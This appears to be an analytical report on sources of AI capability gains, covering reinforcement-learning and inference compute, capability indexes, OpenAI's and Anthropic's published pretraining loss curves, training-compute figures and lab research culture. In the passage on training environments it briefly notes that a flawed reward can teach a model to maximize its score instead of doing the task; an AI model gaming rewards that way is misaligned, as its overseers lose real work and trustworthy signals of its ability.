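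| Tokens per answer | Reinforcement learning | Inference for a billion answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2,700 | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.41 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The middle option uses close to the least total compute possible. With T × I² held constant, the sum of T and total inference compute is lowest when inference uses twice as much compute as reinforcement learning. For a model that will answer only a million questions, the 10,000-token option already uses too much compute on training, and longer answers would reduce the total.

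The formula oversimplifies the exchange. No score can exceed 100%, so both lines must eventually flatten. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen the chains of thought, so some of the gain on the training chart probably came from extra inference. The rate also depends on how the model uses the inference compute. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute.

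OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a single system that decides when to respond quickly and when to think for longer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in training compute to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

### Why one compute multiplier doesn't fit

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning. In Epoch AI's scores, the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models are 15.2 points apart and differ tenfold in training compute. Llama 3.1's 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter models are 13.6 points apart and differ about 53-fold, which is 7.9 points for each tenfold increase. These two slopes give very different answers:

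| Comparison | Rise in ECI | Gain with the Llama 2 slope | Gain with the Llama 3.1 slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 points | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18.3 points | 16 times | 200 times |

The first comparison probably understates the gain, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned V3 on outputs from an early reasoning model. The second comparison reflects almost a year of other changes as well as reasoning.

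A more precise slope wouldn't solve the problem, because the gain depends on the task and on how many tokens the model may use. R1 improves on V3 much more on the AIME than on tests of factual knowledge, where long reasoning helps less. Each gain would therefore have to be reported with its task and inference budget. Even then, the calculation equates a model that uses thousands of tokens to answer with a larger one that answers immediately, although the two may cost very different amounts to run.

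### Equal loss, unequal ability

The clearest evidence that these gains came from outside pretraining appeared in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses. OpenAI's appeared in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Anthropic's in Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan also gave ability scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The values below are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, with Epoch AI's scores alongside for comparison.

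| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses aren't comparable. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

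o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index of model ability, though their pretraining losses were nearly the same. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Lower loss still helped, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points. Pachocki proposes capping pretraining loss to pace AI development, but such a cap would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3.

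The near-identical losses suggest that o1 and o3 started from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o or a very similar one, so comparing them with GPT-4o is close to a controlled experiment on everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. That is reasonable, but it can't be checked from these figures, because OpenAI may also have changed its fine-tuning data, and o1 and o3 used far more inference compute per answer.

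Claude 3.6 Sonnet had no extended reasoning mode but still gained 2.9 points over its predecessor, presumably from better training after pretraining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with such a mode, gained another 7.6 points. This limited evidence suggests that ordinary improvements in fine-tuning explain some of the rise at equal loss, and that the move to reasoning probably explains more.

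Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the same data that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He also notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected the losses for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it could distort comparisons with GPT-4 but shouldn't affect the comparison with o1 and o3.

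### A jump and a steeper trend

Progress on public benchmarks sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Using the two Llama slopes again, the extra 8 points are equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by an extra 3 to 10 times each year. Part of that gain comes from higher spending on inference and reinforcement learning rather than from algorithmic progress.

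Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of the four measures of ability, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't directed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers easily. The speed-up may therefore be smaller on work that is harder to grade.

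A separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI trend to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The date may be early because a continuous line has to bend before a sudden jump in order to fit it. But several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute, so the dates alone can't show which mattered most.

### One gain or many?

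Much of the early progress may have come from a one-time opportunity. Reinforcement learning began with a very small share of training compute, so laboratories could increase it quickly without spending much more overall. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that the company increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude to produce o3.

If reinforcement learning takes 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, as in the figures for R1-Zero, a developer can increase it 27-fold before the two are equal, which would almost double total training compute. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points on the AIME, as on the o1 chart, the 27-fold increase would add about 21 points. After two increases as large as the one before o3, reinforcement learning would already use more compute than pretraining. Once the two are equal, reinforcement learning can grow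 only about as fast as the whole training budget, unless pretraining shrinks.

This argument predicts a slowdown, and none had appeared by mid-2026. The highest score Epoch AI gave any model rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. But pretraining was improving again by then, which could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reasoning. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026.

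Laboratories may also have made the change at different times. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speed-up of about two times, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that this sequence kept the overall frontier moving fast. On this view, Anthropic's recent acceleration may be a delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, and people have been too quick to credit AI coding assistants.

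Epoch AI's scores partly support this. The best Claude model improved by about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to June 2026. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which introduced extended reasoning in February 2025, had already brought a gain of 7.5 points in four months. Anthropic therefore had some of the benefit of reasoning well before its trend became steeper, so the early gain and the later acceleration may have separate causes.

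Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because anyone can measure the loss of the pretrained model underneath. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a November 2026 analysis by Ivanov, covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each pretrained model's loss on web pages, code and other text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusting for their different tokenizers. He fitted an equation that predicts a reasoning model's ECI from that loss and the model's release date.

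At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same era. The 52% in the title is 6.9 divided by 13.3, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the overall frontier, which would lower the share to about 42%.

All 19 are reasoning models, so the original switch to reasoning can't explain the 6.9 points. Gains outside pretraining continued for at least 18 months after R1. These gains may not have come from better algorithms, because developers also used more compute for reinforcement learning, let their models think for longer and trained them on the outputs of stronger models. Closed models at the frontier have no stronger public model to copy, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them.

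If it does, capping pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would be smaller if laboratories responded by moving more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which is one of Kaplan's main objections to such a cap.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Pretraining became a reliable investment once researchers could predict the result of a large run from small ones. Reinforcement learning on language models is only starting to reach that stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits the share of new problems that a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

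R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate before training and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, B determines how steeply the curve rises, and Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted the rest of it.

If a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and B equals 1, it solves 40% of problems at Cmid. Ten times more compute raises that to 56%, and another tenfold increase raises it to just under 60%. Near the middle, this curve looks much like the straight lines on OpenAI's charts, so those charts can't show how close o1 was to its ceiling.

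Some recipes learn quickly at first but level off at a lower success rate, so a laboratory that compares them only in short runs may pick the wrong one. Besides saving compute, a better recipe may reach a success rate that the old one never would. In that case the compute-equivalent gain is infinite, which is one more reason to distrust a single multiplier.

Starting from a larger model also helps, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that error on mathematics problems falls as a power of the compute or data used. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the exponent levelled off as models grew. Reusing the same problems a moderate number of times worked nearly as well as training on new ones.

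Reinforcement learning still has no general scaling law comparable to Chinchilla's. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the field as lacking a guiding principle for predictable scaling. It reports rules that predicted results at up to 100 times more compute, but only for small agents in two game-like environments. In one of them, the best network size did not rise steadily with compute.

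A laboratory can raise the ceiling by training its models on new kinds of problems, but each kind needs a reliable way to check the answers. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's post, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Designing and checking these environments takes skilled work as well as compute, and for tasks such as running a long research project, finding out whether an attempt succeeded may take weeks.

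## What do the laboratories' own loss curves show?

OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between early 2023 and the end of 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. Anthropic's fell more steadily. Laboratories rarely publish such data, and the estimates in earlier sections were made without it. The curves reflect more compute, better algorithms and better data together, so they don't measure algorithmic progress alone.

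### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The first two values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from 机器之心.

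| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

A loss of 0.99 is like guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.761 is like guessing among 2.1. Losses on web text are much higher, around 1.9 in the earlier examples, because web text is less predictable than code.

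Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The first falls by 0.022 a year from 2022. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is between about 4 and 10 depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

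The ratio is fragile because the first slope is close to zero. Most of the fall before 2026 came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 probably share a pretrained model, so they may be one measurement counted three times. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was also close to GPT-4, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Part of OpenAI's improvement in early 2026 therefore only returned it to a loss it had already reached. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year.

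Research could also have advanced while the curve stayed flat. If OpenAI matched GPT-4's loss with less training compute, that was algorithmic progress by definition, but a chart of loss against time wouldn't show it. OpenAI did train some smaller models in this period, including GPT-5.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's losses since Claude 1. 机器之心 lists these values:

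| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
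| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Only the shapes of the companies' loss curves are comparable. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 doesn't show that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761, because the companies used different test text, and repetitive text gives a lower loss. Their tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, may also differ, and shorter tokens are individually easier to predict. The irreducible loss also depends on the text, so equal falls in loss could represent different amounts of progress.

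机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply down in 2026, but the losses of the released models only weakly support this. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by another 0.013 in about half a year, or between 0.02 and 0.03 a year. The loss of the unreleased models fell faster, by 0.013 between August and November, or about 0.05 a year. 机器之心 gives no values between February 2025 and April 2026, so some of the drop to 0.250 may also have come in early 2026.

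METR's reading is similar. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has probably fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

Over a longer period, the two companies look more alike. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% over a similar length of time, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. This could be a coincidence, because the test texts are so different, but it fits the idea that OpenAI's steep fall in 2026 made up for a slow start.

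### Most Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP

At about the same time, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and co-founder, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many used much less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes a later clarification that these totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

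If training compute had grown fivefold every year since Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP in March 2022, a training run in late 2026 would use about 10^27 FLOP. Most Claude models were trained with less than a tenth of that, so Anthropic has probably relied more on better algorithms and data than the general trend would suggest.

Kaplan draws the same conclusion. According to 机器之心, he argues that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

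McCandlish gave an upper limit for most models, not a figure for each, so his statement can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. The exceptions may also be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models from public information, suspects in the discussion under backslashN's post that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov had also guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and lowered the guess after McCandlish's statement. Many of the estimates in earlier sections depend on outsiders' guesses of training compute, so errors like this affect them. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, they have underestimated how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling.

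The figure also matters for regulation, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心.

### Converting a fall in loss into compute

With C as effective compute and E as the irreducible loss, or floor, the scaling law L = E + kC^(−g) can also convert a fall in loss into growth in compute. If an older model has loss L1 and a newer one has loss L2, effective compute has grown by a factor of

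M = ((L1 − E) / (L2 − E))^(1/g)

The result depends on the reducible loss, L − E, and nobody outside OpenAI knows E for its test text. It must be below 0.732, the lowest loss OpenAI has reported. Suppose first that E is 0.4, and take g = 0.18 from the corrected Chinchilla fit. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the reducible loss fell from 0.504 to 0.361:

M = (0.504 / 0.361)^(1/0.18) = 1.40^5.6 ≈ 6

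If E is 0.6 instead, the reducible loss fell from 0.304 to 0.161:

M = (0.304 / 0.161)^(1/0.18) = 1.89^5.6 ≈ 34

The loss falls by 0.143 whichever floor is assumed. That is 28% of the reducible loss with the lower floor and 47% with the higher one, and a 47% reduction takes far more compute. A floor of 0.7 would give a compute factor of about 800.

The value of g is at least as uncertain as the floor. The 0.18 comes from web text and doesn't seem to suit OpenAI's code. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was about tenfold by OpenAI's convention for version numbers, but with g = 0.18 the fall from 0.91 to 0.876 converts to less than a doubling at either floor. To make that step tenfold, g has to be about 0.03 with the lower floor and 0.05 with the higher one. The growth from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra is then a factor of about 70,000 or 300,000.

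This check also has a weakness, because the published losses may not be adjusted for GPT-4o's new tokeniser. If that tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens, and GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token becomes 0.91/0.95 ≈ 0.958 on the new scale. The drop in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would then more than double, and the two estimates would fall to about 130 and 280.

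| How g is chosen | Growth in effective compute, floor of 0.4 | Growth in effective compute, floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla fit on web text | 6 times | 34 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 counts as tenfold | 70,000 times | 300,000 times |
| The same, with 5% fewer tokens after GPT-4 | 130 times | 280 times |

For comparison, if training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows about 870-fold in two and a half years. Some of the table's estimates are higher than this and others are lower, so we can't tell from the loss curve alone whether OpenAI's progress was slow or extraordinarily fast.

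Even a reliable value of M would include the growth in actual compute. Suppose M is 280 and GPT-6.2 Astra used 56 times as much training compute as GPT-4o, consistent with fivefold annual growth. Algorithms and data would then account for the remaining factor of 5, or 1.9 times a year. But OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show how much compute grew. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

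### Larger runs after a pause

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information already explains most of the bend in OpenAI's curve. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping scale-ups, using computing capacity that it had not yet put into pretraining.

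gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but considers it the hypothesis that others have to beat and criticises METR's report for leaving it out. It fits the evidence well. OpenAI's loss was flat for years except for GPT-4.5, which was deliberately larger, and then fell at about the time Spud appeared. Anthropic's loss had kept falling, and its curve shows a much weaker bend.

If gw is right, the steep slope should be temporary, since OpenAI can use up a backlog only once. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when the unreleased model's loss was 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. The two years of stored-up research also count as algorithmic progress, but they make 2026 look unusually fast and the years before it unusually slow, without changing the total.

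### Better algorithms and better data

Anthropic's curve gives weak evidence of a better training recipe. Opus 5.5 had a lower loss than Fable 5.1, which came out a month earlier and belongs to a line of apparently larger models. Nesov guesses that new training methods became available in 2026 and gave about a threefold gain in effective compute, and that Opus 5.5 was one of the first models to use them. He estimates that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the new methods would reduce that to 10^26.

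But he also suspects that both companies continue to pretrain existing models on more text, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with extra training. Such training lowers loss by using more compute, even if the recipe hasn't changed. Faster algorithmic progress could also have several causes, including the use of AI in the research, and the loss data can't show which ones are responsible.

Better data is also a plausible cause. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) found larger gains, at a small scale, from new text than from new model designs. OpenAI's choice of test text makes the effect of data especially hard to judge, because a model trained on more code usually gets better at predicting code, whether or not it improves at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as an example of the fairly boring work that can still bring gains.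 If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its curve overstates the general improvement.

Broad measures of ability give some reason to suspect this. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. If the sevenfold acceleration in loss reflected an equally large one in general ability, both indexes should probably have started rising faster.

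METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested another explanation in a research note on 5 December, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Using them better can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, as happened with o1 and o3. The balance between this kind of improvement and lower loss has varied over time among OpenAI's models, so the indexes could have risen steadily while the loss stayed flat at first and then fell steeply. METR presents this as a possibility, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

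Both explanations could be partly true. If OpenAI mainly added code, its models' loss on other kinds of text should have fallen much less, but if METR's researchers are right, the loss should have fallen quickly on most kinds of text.

### Is the bend a measurement error?

A change of tokeniser could produce a false drop in loss, but to explain the whole fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the new tokeniser would have to split the same code into about 19% more tokens. The known change came with GPT-4o and brought in a larger vocabulary, which tends to reduce the number of tokens. That change is more likely to have hidden progress after GPT-4 than to have created the fall in 2026.

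The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set makes each loss a less certain measure of how well a model predicts code in general. It affects comparisons between models less, since an unusually hard file raises the loss of all of them. Random error also seems unlikely to produce a fall of 0.14. Systematic error is more worrying. For example, newer training data might contain code that closely resembles the test files, even if it excludes the files themselves.

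Some training choices can also change the loss without making the final model better or worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, extra training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data. He raises them because a developer could use them to stay under a limit on loss. But these choices can also vary between models for ordinary reasons, so differences of a few thousandths, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3, may mean nothing.

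Anthropic's curve also falls in 2026 and is based on different text, so the whole improvement is unlikely to be an error. The curve is less useful for estimating the size of the acceleration, which is much clearer in OpenAI's data.

The training compute for each model would help most in deciding between these explanations, because it would show whether OpenAI reached lower losses by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. Figures for the models released while the curve was flat would be as useful as those for the recent ones. Losses on ordinary prose and on code from other organisations would show how general the gain is. If OpenAI also reported loss per byte of text instead of per token, changes of tokeniser would no longer affect the comparison.

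## Can a laboratory's research culture keep producing improvements?

A well-run laboratory can probably find some important improvements months before its rivals, but there is little evidence that any one culture produces them reliably. The best-known successes came while laboratories' staff and computing power were growing very quickly, and often built on ideas rivals had published.

### Who makes the claim

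OpenAI's record is the strongest argument that a laboratory's culture can keep producing improvements. Its researchers developed GPT-style pretraining and then reasoning models, and each time much of the field followed. In the podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, attributes this to a culture that has lasted since he joined in 2018. He says OpenAI looks for the next paradigm rather than trying to replicate other laboratories' results or win a few weeks' lead on benchmarks. He argues that whoever finds a new paradigm can shape how it develops and explore the related ideas first.

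Chen also expects the successes to continue. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), a later interview, he said people had often predicted that some bottleneck would halt scaling, and that better engineering or a new idea had always overcome it.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, makes a similar argument about his own company. In a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, he said secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI can't stop others from catching up. He thinks DeepSeek's lasting advantage is its team, which builds up know-how and a culture that can innovate.

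Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks a laboratory's ability to keep finding improvements is becoming more valuable. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because they knew roughly what they would get for their money, so they all did the same thing, and there are now more companies than ideas. He expects another age of research, with much bigger computers.

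All three men use such claims to help recruit researchers and raise money. Chen thinks probably few big new bets remain before models can do much of the research themselves, so a better culture might matter for only a few more discoveries.

### Testing ideas on a ladder of small runs

No laboratory can afford to test every idea at full scale. Researchers instead train small models with and without a change, then repeat the comparison at several larger sizes. They fit a scaling curve to each version's results and extrapolate both curves to the compute budget of the planned model. If the changed version still looks better, the change may go into the final run.

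The example below uses invented numbers to show why a ladder saves so much compute. In it, a laboratory plans a final run of 10^25 FLOP and drops about two thirds of the remaining ideas at each step.

| Compute for each test | Ideas tested | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 100 | 1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^21 FLOP | 30 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

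The tests use 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, or 4.4% of the final run. Testing all 100 ideas at every step would use about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the final run.

The saving depends on dropping ideas early, which is risky when their value changes with scale. The Chinchilla correction made almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP, so a laboratory following a strict ladder would have dropped it at the smallest scale. In some tests, by contrast, the advantage of the optimiser Muon shrank as models grew. Researchers therefore have to decide when to ignore a disappointing small-scale result, one area where experience and judgement could give a laboratory an edge.

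Bugs make that decision harder. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), a joint interview, Chen and Jakub Pachocki said bugs can go unnoticed for months and invalidate a team's experiments. OpenAI had to work through several such problems to get its first reasoning models and its larger pretrained models working. Sutskever says a strong belief about what ought to work keeps a researcher going when the data contradict it, since a bug may be the cause. But the same belief can keep a researcher working on a bad idea, and Chen and Pachocki stress that researchers have to be honest with themselves about whether an idea is working.

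### Adding up small gains

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* puts the most common improvements at about 1.2 times. Gains of this size are hard to detect. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a 1.2-fold gain lowers the loss by about 0.024 at 10^20 FLOP but by only 0.005 at 10^24, a difference small enough for random variation between runs to hide.

Careful engineering reduces bugs and makes tests better controlled, which helps a laboratory tell real gains from noise and keep fewer useless changes. Chen objects to ranking researchers above engineers because much of the work on a large model consists of finding small percentage gains, for example by speeding up the code that runs on the chips or keeping the arithmetic accurate.

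In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that the field now judges its best researchers by how well they can implement and scale their ideas. But he expects coding agents to take over much of the engineering within a few years. A laboratory whose advantage lies in careful execution could then lose it, while good ideas would become more valuable.

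### Protecting long bets

Chen and Pachocki rank about 300 research projects every one to two months and allocate compute accordingly. Chen says the hardest decisions are the refusals. By June 2026, OpenAI was concentrating on three to five large bets from each research group. It assigned most of the compute for these bets centrally and gave managers a smaller, flexible pool for ideas they believed in.

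This arrangement gives an unproven project some protection from teams that can promise quicker results. But if the laboratory's leaders choose the wrong direction, the whole laboratory follows them. Chen says researchers can still change the plan with hard evidence, and that some core parts of OpenAI's research began this way.

Researchers also need to know what their colleagues have learned. Before joining OpenAI, Chen worked in high-frequency trading and disliked how people in that industry hid discoveries even from others in the same firm. In an AI laboratory, that habit would waste a lot of compute on repeated experiments.

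Laboratories are less open with outsiders. Sutskever declined to explain his ideas about how models could learn more like people, because researchers no longer discuss all such ideas freely. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes its methods and model weights. Liang says the company loses nothing by publishing, and that it helps attract talented people, who like to see others build on their work.

### How much compute goes to experiments

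Final training runs take up a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The estimate is based on documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.

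The largest final run in that period was GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $370 million. That would be most of the roughly $480 million OpenAI spent on the final runs of all the models it released or announced over about a year.

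*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives similar estimates for two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
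| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remaining spending pays for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The shares also measure spending, not FLOP, and experiments' share of FLOP is probably lower because they tend to leave chips idle more often than large runs do. Still, Chen confirmed the general picture for OpenAI when he said that exploration takes more compute than training the final model.

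OpenAI's budget has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for research and development compute in 2025. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so the share spent on final runs may have fallen. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to total compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total, but there is no published figure for how much of that is for research.

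If all this exploration produced only ideas, followers could wait for the results and use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because one video model accounts for about 40% of its final-run compute, and leaving out that family of models lowers the share to 12.2%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, but it suggests that followers can't skip the experiments altogether, as we would expect if much of the useful knowledge is practical know-how.

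### OpenAI's path to o1

OpenAI worked on reinforcement learning before it had useful language models. According to Chen and Pachocki, its researchers struggled for a long time to find an environment where training would teach a model about the real world. One idea was to simulate an island where agents would learn to cooperate and compete. Pretrained language models solved part of the problem because they already had a detailed understanding of human language. OpenAI then looked for a way to make reinforcement learning work on them.

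Chen said in December 2025 that OpenAI had made its big bet on reasoning more than two years earlier, so in 2023 at the latest. Many people thought it was a mistake. Pretraining and fine-tuning were working well, and even people inside the company asked why they should invest in anything else. Chen credits Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to continue, and says getting the whole company behind the project took a lot of steering. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

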